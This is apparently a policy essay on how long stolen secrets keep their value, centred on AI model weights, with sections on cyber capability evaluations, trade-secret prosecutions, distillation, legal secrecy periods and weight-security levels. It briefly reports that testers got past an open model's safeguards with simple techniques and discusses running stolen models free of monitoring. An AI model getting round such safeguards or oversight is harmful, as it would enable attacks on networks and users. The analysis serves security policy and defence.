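| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
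| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |

A model can be only months behind the best models overall and still lack an important ability. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the exploit-writing test, which awards marks for partial progress. But it did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models achieved it in 20 on average. In July a thief who needed that ability could have gained a great deal from stealing a closed model's weights, even though the best open-weight models were only months behind.

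These lags suggest that the present-value model was too generous to stolen weights. It gave them a half-life of one year and a value of 116, before subtracting the cost of complementary assets. Suppose instead that the thief's advantage starts at 100 a year and falls in a straight line to nothing over six months, as open-weight models catch up. After the five weeks that the thief needs to get the model running, the advantage is down to 80 a year and has about 0.4 years left:

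½ × 80 × 0.4 = 16

That is less than the 20 assumed for the complementary assets, so this thief would lose money. A thief who wants the weights for a single attack could still gain, since the attack might take only a few days.

### GPT-5's four months in the lead

Sales also indicate how long a model stays valuable. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimated what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its leading model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 replaced it.

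The release dates are certain, but most of the financial figures are estimates. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Assuming steady growth, Sevilla and colleagues estimated revenue of about $6 billion for the four months. This covers all of OpenAI's products, because they had no figures for individual models. They estimated the computing cost of serving users at about $4 billion, based on a reported profit margin for the whole year.

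That leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion. Sevilla and colleagues first estimated it at about $3 billion, but in March 2026 they raised their estimate of computing costs. They compare the profit with about $5 billion of research spending in the four months before GPT-5's launch. Even at a profit margin of 45 per cent, the top of their range, the gross profit would be only $2.7 billion.

The $5 billion is harder to interpret than the profit. It is based on the assumption that work on GPT-5 began in April 2025, although research on earlier models also contributed to GPT-5. But some of the spending will also help later models, so charging all of it to GPT-5 understates how profitable the model was.

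A four-month lead would be less of a problem for a thief than for the developer, because the thief has no research spending to recover. But OpenAI already had hundreds of millions of users when it launched GPT-5, while a thief starting without customers might spend most of the four months looking for them.

### Three clocks

GPT-5 worked just as well the day after OpenAI replaced it. How fast stolen weights lose value therefore depends on whether the thief wants a commercial edge, cheap access to a given level of ability, or the ability itself.

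The commercial edge disappears fastest, because it lasts only until customers can get something better elsewhere. Sevilla and colleagues write that Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed GPT-5 within about three months.

The price of equal capability also falls quickly. AISI compared the cost of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. Stealing Opus 4.5 in November could have saved a thief with 1,000 such tasks $12,500, before paying for chips. By April, the same theft would have saved only $280, because the thief could have used DeepSeek instead. The gap was smaller between GLM-5.2, at $6.12, and Opus 4.6, at $15.17. These are list prices for tasks that were easy for both models, so the price of harder work may have fallen less.

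Hardware costs fall as well. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A thief who needs a server today might therefore do the same work next year on a desktop computer with a legal model.

A stolen model's absolute capability does not decline. A model that could break into a hospital's network on the day of the theft can still do so three years later, unless the hospital has improved its defences. The hospital's protection depends on whether someone has found the weaknesses, fixed them and installed the fixes. Installation can take longest, and attackers can use the delay, as the Firefox experiment in Ament, Edelman and Barry's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) showed.

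The theft of a model adds to the danger only until anyone can download an equally capable one, though an attack made in that time can have lasting effects. After that, the stolen model can still do harm, but an attacker no longer needs it, and keeping the original secret protects almost nobody.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Anthropic gave it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

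Nobody stole the model, but the dates show how its value to a thief would have changed. In April a thief would have had an ability that ordinary customers could not buy, and defenders were only beginning to look for the flaws it could exploit. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. In CAISI's tests it scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on security puzzles (71 per cent against 66) but lower on writing exploits (41 per cent against 57). CAISI had switched off some of the safeguards ordinary customers face, so a criminal with a GPT-5.5 subscription would have got less help than these scores suggest.

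On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use with safeguards. Anyone could then pay to use such a model for legitimate work, so a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would have lost most of its commercial advantage after about two months. Attackers would still have wanted the copy because they could run it without Anthropic's safeguards or monitoring.

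That advantage shrank when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners, but by late September the model was available without effective safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. They describe its abilities as strong and of the same kind as those of Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic announced that model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Barry's figure of 6 to 7 months suggests a similar timescale.

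Defenders therefore had roughly five months before attackers could legally get comparable help. AISI calls this kind of interval a preparation time. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in April and used it immediately, defenders would have lost nearly all of that time. A theft in September would have harmed them much less. The thief could not have used either model to exploit the vulnerabilities that defenders had found and fixed since April, but any vulnerabilities still unfixed, including those already found, would have been as exploitable as before.

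### What would make stolen weights last longer

Published lags may understate how long a stolen model stays ahead of open-weight models if the thief takes it before launch. Epoch AI and Raschka both compare open-weight models with publicly available closed models, and both note that developers may have better ones in private. If a thief took a model three months before its release, and open-weight models started to close the gap only after the release, the value of the weights in the six-month example would rise from 16 to 40. But other developers can reach similar abilities even when a model is kept off the market, as happened with Mythos Preview.

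A wider gap would also lengthen the shelf life, but the gap has not consistently widened or narrowed. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or 7 points, in October 2025, and it was slightly larger the following May. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported a gap of only five points on the same index in September. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which was higher than an earlier trend would have predicted, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

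*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A leading developer jumps ahead with an advance, such as models that reason at length before answering. Others then work out how it was done, partly by distillation, and catch up. Over the three cycles so far, the time open-weight models took to match the first closed model fell by about half with each cycle. Three cycles are few for a trend, and Cloutier and colleagues used different tests for each. If they are right, stolen weights keep their value longest when taken just after a jump. AISI similarly warns that its figure of 4 to 7 months may not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

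The largest change would come from models that speed up AI research. Sevilla and colleagues mention that a company could use better models to accelerate its own research and turn a small lead into a large one. A thief with enough chips and researchers could try the same. If a stolen model doubled the speed of the thief's research for six months, the thief would do a year's work in that time and gain six months. That gain could remain after the stolen model was out of date.

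However, the owner would have the same model and probably more chips. If the owner also doubled its speed, it would supersede the stolen weights sooner, and the thief might fall further behind the owner while pulling ahead of everyone else. The weights would then have a short shelf life relative to the owner's next model but a long one relative to publicly downloadable models.

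## Prosecutions and incident records on what thieves take and when

If thieves choose targets by portability, value density and shelf life, known thefts of short-lived secrets, such as trading code, should mostly benefit rivals that can use them at once. Secrets that need factories, such as drug processes and weapon designs, should go to governments or established companies. Highly portable secrets, such as AI weights, should attract many kinds of thief, because anyone who can rent a few servers could use them or look for a buyer.

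### What makes goods attractive to thieves

In *Hot Products*, a review for Britain's Home Office, Clarke (1999) found that thieves of ordinary goods concentrate on a small range of things. Burglars often take jewellery, cash and video recorders, but seldom food processors, which may be just as valuable and easy to find. Clarke concluded that thieves prefer goods that are concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable (easy to sell). The table is a rough attempt to apply these six qualities to secrets.

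| Quality | Drug process | Weapon design | Trading strategy | AI weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealable | Yes, if the drug does not reveal it | Until a copy appears in public | Yes, if the trades are small | Yes in private use, less so in a public service |
| Removable | Some documents, perhaps a vial of cells | Thousands of files | A few pages, or memory | A terabyte or more |
| Available | To process engineers | To contractors' staff and hackers | To traders and programmers | To few people in full |
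| Valuable | To drug companies | To governments | To anyone with capital | To anyone with chips |
| Enjoyable | No | To a few enthusiasts | No | To hobbyists |
| Disposable | Few buyers | Very few buyers | Mainly through a new job | Many possible buyers |

Model weights are the hardest of the four to remove. Clarke repeats a story about the American West, in which robbers stopped holding up silver shipments once the owners cast the metal into 600-pound lumps. Size protects a terabyte of weights much less, since it fits on a pocket-sized drive, but a company can at least set an alarm to go off when that much data leaves its network.

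Clarke suggests that how much thieves steal may depend largely on how easily they can dispose of the goods. In one study he cites, police posed as buyers of stolen cars, and car theft in the surrounding area rose. Most secrets are hard to sell because of Arrow's paradox: buyers can't judge what information is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Su Bin complained that selling was difficult even when he had files about a military transport aircraft.

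Tools for breaking into computers are an exception, because brokers openly buy them. In February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on one such broker, the Russian company Operation Zero, for its part in the theft of an American company's trade secrets. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), this was the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. Peter Williams, a manager at the defence contractor L3Harris, had pleaded guilty to selling a Russian broker at least eight components of such tools. Prosecutors put the contractor's loss at $35 million, while Williams received about $1.3 million, less than 4 per cent of that. Even this low price was evidently enough to tempt a well-paid employee. If a similar broker began buying AI weights, more insiders would presumably consider stealing them.

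### Employees on their way out

The best data on insiders come from CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) examined 48 cases from American courts. In 56 per cent of cases, the insider took material within a month of leaving. At the time of the theft, 65 per cent of the insiders had accepted another job or started a competing company.

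In 79 per cent of the cases, insiders took material from their own area of work, and in 48 per cent they had helped to develop it. Their familiarity with the material makes the secret more portable, because they bring some of the tacit knowledge that the files lack.

Few of the thieves seem to have sold what they took. In 21 of the 48 cases, a leader recruited others to steal for a larger purpose. About half of these groups planned a competing product or wanted to win the victim's clients, and 38 per cent were helping a competitor that was going to employ them. Only 10 per cent, or about two groups, sold the information to a competitor. People who cannot easily sell a secret tend to use it themselves or take it to a new employer, as Clarke's argument would suggest.

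The thieves took software or source code in 31 per cent of cases, product designs or formulas in another 31 per cent, business plans in 17 per cent and customer information in 15 per cent. A customer list is a good example of a portable secret because a salesperson can start using it on the first day of a new job, although it would hardly interest a foreign government.

A later CERT study looked more closely at timing. Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, found 26 cases with exact dates for both the last theft and the departure. They fitted a curve to the gaps between the two dates. Counting back from the insider's last day at work, each day has a chance of about 2 per cent of being the day of the last theft, provided that no later day was. The share of last thefts that fall within the final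 n days is therefore:

share = 1 − 0.9795ⁿ

For 60 days this gives about 70 per cent, and for three weeks about 35 per cent. These percentages are rough because the curve fitted the 26 cases poorly. They also cover only the last theft, and in 29 per cent of the 48 earlier cases the insider had started stealing more than a month before leaving. One woman sent documents to a foreign company for almost two years before she resigned.

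This timing is not evidence about shelf life, because employees lose access when they leave, whatever they want to take. A thief who wants a trading signal has reason to wait until just before leaving to get the newest version, but one who wants a fifty-year-old formula also has to act by the last day.

### Who receives the secrets

In a quarter of the 48 cases, the insider gave the information to a foreign company or government. On average, these thefts cost the victims over four times as much as thefts that benefited someone in the United States. In *Spotlight On*, Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013) examined 29 thefts with foreign beneficiaries. More than 70 per cent of the insiders were scientists or engineers, compared with 21 per cent where the beneficiary was American. Technical secrets probably keep more of their value abroad than customer lists, which lose most of their use outside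 the customers' market.

Nearly all of the 29 thefts were meant to help a competitor or start a new business. Competitors with their own plants are expected recipients, since using the secrets requires factories, but new businesses are more surprising because they must first acquire plants, staff and customers. The founders of JHL Biotech took this harder route, using Genentech's documents to start a company, and made money from an investor before they had a drug to sell.

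Fewer prosecutions involve theft for foreign governments than the political debate suggests. American law distinguishes ordinary trade-secret theft from economic espionage, in which the thief intends to benefit a foreign government or a body it controls (Congressional Research Service, *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*). *§ 5.04 Prosecutions Under the EEA* (2020) counts 188 prosecutions for ordinary theft and 18 for economic espionage between 1996 and 2019. In 2020 the Justice Department said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state, and that about 60 per cent of its trade-secret cases had some connection to China.

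The 18 cases are a poor measure of how many secrets reach governments. Ritti (2026) reports in *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions* that prosecutors have found it hard to prove the additional elements of economic espionage, and that Congress is considering changing the law. Prosecutors can also use other laws for military secrets, as they did against Su, and CERT's study of foreign beneficiaries left out classified and export-controlled information. Both sources therefore contain too few weapon designs to show where such designs usually go.

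Prosecutors sometimes charge the theft of defence technology as ordinary trade-secret theft. The engineer Chenguang Gong pleaded guilty to that offence and received a 46-month sentence. According to the US Department of Justice, he transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles, some of them on technology for detecting missile launches. He took about half of the files after accepting a job with a competitor, much like the insiders in CERT's sample.

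### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer involved trade secrets about computing infrastructure, not model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer for its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole trade secrets describing Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

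Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government counted 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages. The government described only 105 of the documents, about one in twelve, as confidential, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. At the 2.5 kilobytes a page assumed earlier for a chemical process, all 14,000 pages would fill 35 megabytes, while the weights of Kimi K3 are more than 40,000 times as large.

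Ding began uploading documents in May 2022, and around June he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, which Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) names as Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Besides the documents, he would have needed their money, a team of engineers and thousands of chips, at a time when American export controls were making the best chips hard to get in China. By the logic of complementary assets, such secrets should have gone to a large cloud computing company, but Ding seems to have taken what his job gave him access to and then looked for a way to use it.

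Most of the uploads ended about eight months before he resigned, so a review of his last 60 days would have missed them. According to his indictment, Google detected a further upload in early December 2023 and later learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, so his search for capital helped to expose him.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he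 sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds. The sanctions target the capital that a thief in Ding's position needs most.

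### No confirmed theft of leading weights

As of 5 December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The weights of some lesser models have leaked. In October 2022 hackers took code and image-generating models from NovelAI, and the files soon appeared online. In 2023 someone posted Meta's Llama weights online. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. All three cases became public because someone published the files, and a thief who kept them for private use might never have been noticed.

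Hackers have also obtained descriptions of AI methods. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions, without reaching the systems that held its models. OpenAI's executives believed the intruder was a private individual. The episode fits the view that algorithmic insights are easier to steal than weights, although it is not publicly known whether anyone used the stolen details.

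The lack of a confirmed theft could mean that developers guard their weights well, that few thieves think a lead of several months is worth the risk, or that thefts have gone undiscovered. Without a confirmed case, the prediction about highly portable secrets remains largely untested for AI. The sale of L3Harris's hacking tools supports the prediction in a related field, since those tools, like model weights, are usable immediately by anyone with the skill to run them.

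### Distillation as a cheaper substitute

Distillation lets a rival get part of a model's value without stealing anything from the developer's computers. The rival opens accounts with the developer, sends many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller ones, but the leading American companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

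In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had disguised their access to its models in order to distil them. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House has since accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with American developers.

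The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions about Anthropic's accusation, and Chinese officials have rejected the White House's accusation. DeepSeek responded to an earlier complaint in a 2025 Nature paper about its model R1. It said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used to train the underlying model might have contained text generated by OpenAI's models. Outsiders cannot easily check either side's account. The scale of the alleged copying also differs greatly between the companies, and DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges could account for only a small part of its models' abilities.

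Distillation is cheap. If each exchange has a 2,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, and the developer charges $5 per million prompt tokens and $25 per million answer tokens, 13 million exchanges would cost about $455,000. That is less than a tenth of what DeepSeek reported spending on V3's final training run. The rival can also keep up with new releases, whereas a stolen file stays as it was on the day of the theft. Anthropic said that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's launch.

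All this reduces what a competing developer would gain from stealing weights. In the earlier six-month example, the weights were worth 16 to the thief before the cost of complementary assets. If distillation already gives the rival half of that advantage, the theft adds only 8. But to distil, the rival still needs chips, engineers and a good model of its own to train, and the resulting model is usually weaker than the original, especially on tasks the questions did not cover.

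Distillation is of little use to a criminal group that cannot train models, or to an intelligence service that wants the exact abilities of the best model. It also does not work on an unreleased model, so restricting access to a model such as Claude Mythos Preview leaves theft as the only way to get it. Better defences against distillation could also make theft more attractive to rivals who can no longer copy a model through its answers.

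### Grievance, loyalty, extortion and publication

Some people steal secrets without working out what the secrets would earn. Moore and colleagues found signs of job dissatisfaction in 23 per cent of their 48 cases. One employee who had been refused a raise took the client database and threatened to put the company out of business. Among the 27 insiders who acted mainly alone, 37 per cent took information just in case they ever needed it. Portability and shelf life may determine how much harm such thefts eventually do, but they hardly explain why the thefts happened.

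Loyalty can also motivate theft. Klaus Fuchs gave away the design of the plutonium bomb out of communist conviction, so nobody could have predicted his decision from the design's price. In 22 of the 29 cases with foreign beneficiaries, the insider meant to help an organisation or government in their country of birth. Collins and colleagues suggest that a sense of duty to that country may override loyalty to an employer. A simpler explanation for many of the cases is that people find jobs, partners and investors most easily where they know the language and have contacts.

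An extortionist can make money from a secret that it cannot use and nobody else wants to buy. The ransomware group LockBit demanded $200 million from Boeing in 2023 and published about 43 gigabytes of its data when the company did not pay. Extortion also avoids Arrow's paradox, because the owner already knows what the information is worth. The value of stolen files to an extortionist depends on how much the owner fears disclosure, so old and commercially useless files can still be valuable if they are embarrassing or contain personal data.

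Others publish secrets for status or amusement, or to win an argument. In 2021 a player of the video game War Thunder posted parts of the manual for Britain's Challenger 2 tank to persuade the developers that their version was inaccurate. Leakers like this may gain almost nothing, but a secret's portability still matters a great deal because it determines how many strangers can use it. Few readers can use a tank manual, but thousands of people built on the Llama weights.

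### How the record misleads

CERT's samples contain only thieves whom American authorities caught and prosecuted. Many of these thefts came to light when a new competitor suddenly appeared, a customer reported something or a colleague became suspicious. One insider demonstrated a slightly altered copy of his former employer's software at a trade show, where his old colleagues saw it. Thieves who use a secret publicly are therefore more likely to appear in the samples.

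Suppose 100 insiders steal secrets to sell a competing product and another 100 steal them for private use. If owners discover 30 per cent of the first group's thefts and 5 per cent of the second's, court records will contain 30 thieves who competed openly and 5 who did not. Researchers using those records would conclude that 86 per cent of thieves wanted to compete, although the true share was half. Private use includes hacking with stolen model weights, cancelling a project based on stolen trial data and adjusting a radar using stolen weapon data, and owners rarely discover such thefts.

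The evidence on timing has a similar bias. Employers are more likely to search the computer records of someone who has just left for a competitor, and they are likely to start with the last few weeks. Someone who copied files years earlier and stayed in the job would attract less attention. CERT's cases also date from before large language models and widespread remote work, so the patterns among today's AI engineers may differ.

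Prosecutors' choices also affect the data. Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018) analysed a random sample of 136 Economic Espionage Act cases with 187 defendants, charged between 1997 and 2015. Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as defendants of other races. If investigators are quicker to suspect people with links to China, they will bring more weak cases and find more of the thefts that benefit China, but miss some thefts that benefit other countries or American rivals. The high Chinese share of prosecutions may therefore partly reflect where investigators looked.

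## How long laws and security plans assume secrets must be kept

Lawmakers, employers and judges often have to decide how long to protect a secret before anyone knows how long it will stay valuable. The periods they choose are rough estimates of its shelf life, and they have something to lose if those estimates are wrong.

### Official and contractual time limits

| Limit | Usual length | What it measures | What else shapes it |
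|---|---|---|---|
| US classification | 10 to 25 years, with exemptions to 50 or 75 | How long disclosure could harm national security | Officials' caution, the cost of reviewing old files |
| FDA exclusivity, new chemical drugs | 5 years from approval | How long a company needs to earn back its trial costs | Patents, political bargaining |
| FDA exclusivity, biological drugs | 12 years from approval | The same | Weaker patents, lobbying |
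| Garden leave at trading firms | A few months to a year, sometimes two | How long a leaver's knowledge can hurt the firm | The leaver's pay, local law |
| Head-start injunction | Months to a few years | How much time the theft saved | The evidence, the date of the trial |

An American official who classifies a document normally sets a date for its release. If no earlier date is suitable, the default is ten years, but the official can choose up to 25. Agencies can keep some records secret for longer, for example if releasing them would weaken the technology in a US weapon. Nuclear weapon designs come under a separate law and have no release date. Officials probably favour secrecy, because they may be blamed for releasing a design too early, while few people notice if it stays secret ten years too long. Even so, 25 years does not look excessive for a weapon. With the 20-year half-life assumed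 in the present-value model, a design would still have 42 per cent of its original yearly value after 25 years.

The FDA's exclusivity periods stop a rival from winning approval by relying on the original company's trials. A rival that runs its own full set of trials can enter the market earlier. The periods therefore depend more on what trials cost than on how quickly the results become outdated. Makers of biological drugs wanted a long period because a copy only has to be similar to the original, so it might avoid the original's patents. The US Federal Trade Commission argued in 2009 that 12 to 14 years was unnecessary, but Congress set the period at 12 years in 2010.

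Exclusivity also delays a thief who has stolen the manufacturing process and wants to sell an approved copy. Someone who steals the process for a biological drug when the drug is approved has to wait at least 12 years to sell a biosimilar in the United States. In the present-value model, increasing the delay from seven years to 12 reduces the value of the drug process from 246 to 118, before subtracting the cost of complementary assets. A process can therefore be worth more to a thief who steals it late in the exclusivity period.

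Garden leave is a period in which a firm pays a departing employee to stay away from competitors. Suppose a trader's knowledge could cost the firm $5 million a year if a competitor used it, and that this figure halves every six months. If the trader's pay is $50,000 a month, the firm should keep paying for about 18 months, after which another month of leave costs more than the loss it prevents. If the knowledge could cost the firm only $1 million a year at first, the leave should last between four and five months. The knowledge loses value at the same rate in both cases, so the length of garden leave is only a loose guide to that rate. The length also depends on the law. California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from working for competitors, while Florida has since 2025 allowed garden leave of up to four years.

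### The head-start rule

Nearly every American state has adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Under the Act, a court should end an injunction once the secret no longer exists, but it can extend the injunction long enough to remove the commercial advantage the thief gained. The aim is to put the thief in the position of an honest competitor.

A case about tape recorders shows how a court can calculate how long to protect a secret. In 1962 the engineer in charge of a precision recorder at Mincom, a division of what is now 3M, left to help found Winston Research. Winston hired many of the technicians who had worked on the recorder and built an equally accurate one in about fourteen months. Mincom wanted a permanent injunction, while Winston opposed any injunction.

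The trial court reasoned that Mincom's secrets would soon come out anyway, because customers could examine the machines it sold. It barred Winston from using the secrets for two years, roughly how long it thought an honest competitor would need to build a rival machine after the information became public. An appeals court upheld the ban in 1965. In a later case about a blade for cutting spiral french fries, the same appeals court upheld an eight-month ban. The 21-month import ban in the Medytox case followed similar reasoning.

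A ban on using a stolen secret should last as long as the thief's head start, which can be much shorter than the secret's shelf life. A chemical process might stay useful for thirty years, but if an honest rival could work it out in two, the ban should last about two years. The ban may also come too late. If a trading signal has a half-life of six months and the case takes two years to reach judgment, only a sixteenth of the signal's yearly value remains. The firm that owns the signal therefore needs a temporary order at the start of the case far more than a final judgment in its favour.

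### When a newer version replaces the secret

Lawyers often say that a trade secret can last for ever if nobody reveals it. Hrdy and Lemley (2021) argue in *Abandoning Trade Secrets* that it can expire sooner, because American law protects information only while its owner gains economic value from keeping it secret. Some courts have treated business information as stale after a few months. In 1999, for example, a court was not persuaded that four-month-old company plans copied by a former Lexis-Nexis employee still had economic value as secrets.

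Courts have reached different results when a newer product had replaced the one that used the secret. Dow Corning accused Xiao of using its first-generation reactor technology in several multimillion-dollar contracts with foreign firms. Xiao argued that later generations had made the technology obsolete. The court rejected the general rule that a newer generation makes an older one obsolete, pointing out that Apple was selling the iPhone 4 and the iPhone 4S at the same time.

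The software company MicroStrategy won an injunction over a document on how to compete with its rival Business Objects. Nearly five years later, the court lifted the injunction because the document was about nine years old and the products it discussed had been off the market for at least seven.

Hrdy and Lemley would ask whether keeping an old secret helps the owner's present business. If Coca-Cola changed its recipe, the old one would still deserve protection, because a rival could use it to compete with the new drink. An old design may also show a competitor how the current product works. But they would end protection for an owner that has left the market and has no plans to return. In one case, enthusiasts wanted the design documents of a 1930s aircraft to restore surviving examples, and the court found that the documents no longer had commercial value to the manufacturer.

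By this test, the weights of a recently retired AI model would usually deserve protection. A rival could sell access to the old model at a low price and take customers from the developer's cheaper current models. The weights might also reveal an architecture that the developer still uses. After a few years, though, anyone might be able to download a better model, and the developer might have changed its architecture. The developer could then struggle to show that secrecy still had any commercial value. No court appears to have tested this question.

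Trade-secret protection depends on the value of secrecy to the owner, while the danger to the public depends on what the model can do. A retired model is as capable as it ever was, so it could lose protection while it was still able to break into a hospital's network. The federal crime of trade-secret theft uses the same definition of a secret, so prosecutors might have to charge the thief under computer-crime laws instead. Such cases could become more common as old weights accumulate. Anthropic, for example, has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

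### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers face a similar question about how long secrets must last, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted data now and read it once someone has broken the encryption. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that large quantum computers would break the public-key encryption in common use, and that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time should change to safer methods sooner than others. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) gives his rule in its usual form. An organisation needs to act if

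X + Y > Z

where X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years it will take to change the encryption, and Z is the number of years until someone can break the old encryption.

The organisation adds X, the years its data must stay secret, to Y, the years it needs to replace its encryption, because it keeps sending data with the old encryption until the change is complete. Data sent on the last day of year Y must stay secret until the end of year X + Y. If the old encryption fails before then, an eavesdropper can read the data while it still matters.

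Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026), in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum*, report that US federal agencies must change how their most important systems exchange encryption keys by the end of 2030, which puts Y at about four years. In their scenarios, the chance that attackers can break RSA, a widely used encryption method, passes 50 per cent between 2029 and 2032, so Z would be about three to six years. All of the authors have ties to a company that sells quantum-resistant encryption, which gives them a commercial interest in early dates.

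A weapon design with a classification period of 25 years, plus four years to change the encryption, gives a total of 29 years, far more than even the later estimate of how long the current encryption will hold. If an eavesdropper recorded the encrypted design today and could read it in six years, 19 years of the classification period would remain. Changing the encryption tomorrow would protect later copies but not the recorded one.

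For a trading signal that matters for one year, X + Y is five years, so the firm is safe if Z is six years but not if it is three. If Z is three, a signal sent today will be stale before anyone can read it. But signals sent between the end of the second year and the end of the fourth, when the firm finishes changing its encryption, could be read while they still matter.

Recent work with AI has made Z harder to estimate. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Z may therefore no longer depend only on progress in quantum computing. Outsiders cannot calculate a new value because the companies have not said which methods are affected. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the new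 US standards for quantum-resistant encryption are not affected. Even so, both companies now plan to change their own systems in the first half of 2027, a step that had been several years away.

If Z turned out to be one year, the trading firm with a four-year plan would send readable signals for three years. The weapon designer would be less affected, because old recordings were already at risk under the earlier estimates. America's National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

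The inequality shows whether some data is at risk, but not how much harm would follow. A single stolen weapon file could matter more than a thousand stale trading signals, but both can satisfy the inequality. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* cites a comparison of four families of models for timing the migration. Their recommendations differed because of how they represented the arrival of quantum computers, how much they discounted future losses, and whether they counted the harm when an eavesdropper records the data or only when someone reads it.

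### Five levels of security for AI weights

Better encryption does not stop a thief who enters the system where the weights are in use. RAND defines five security levels for AI weights according to the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
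| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software through which staff can use the weights but not easily copy them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
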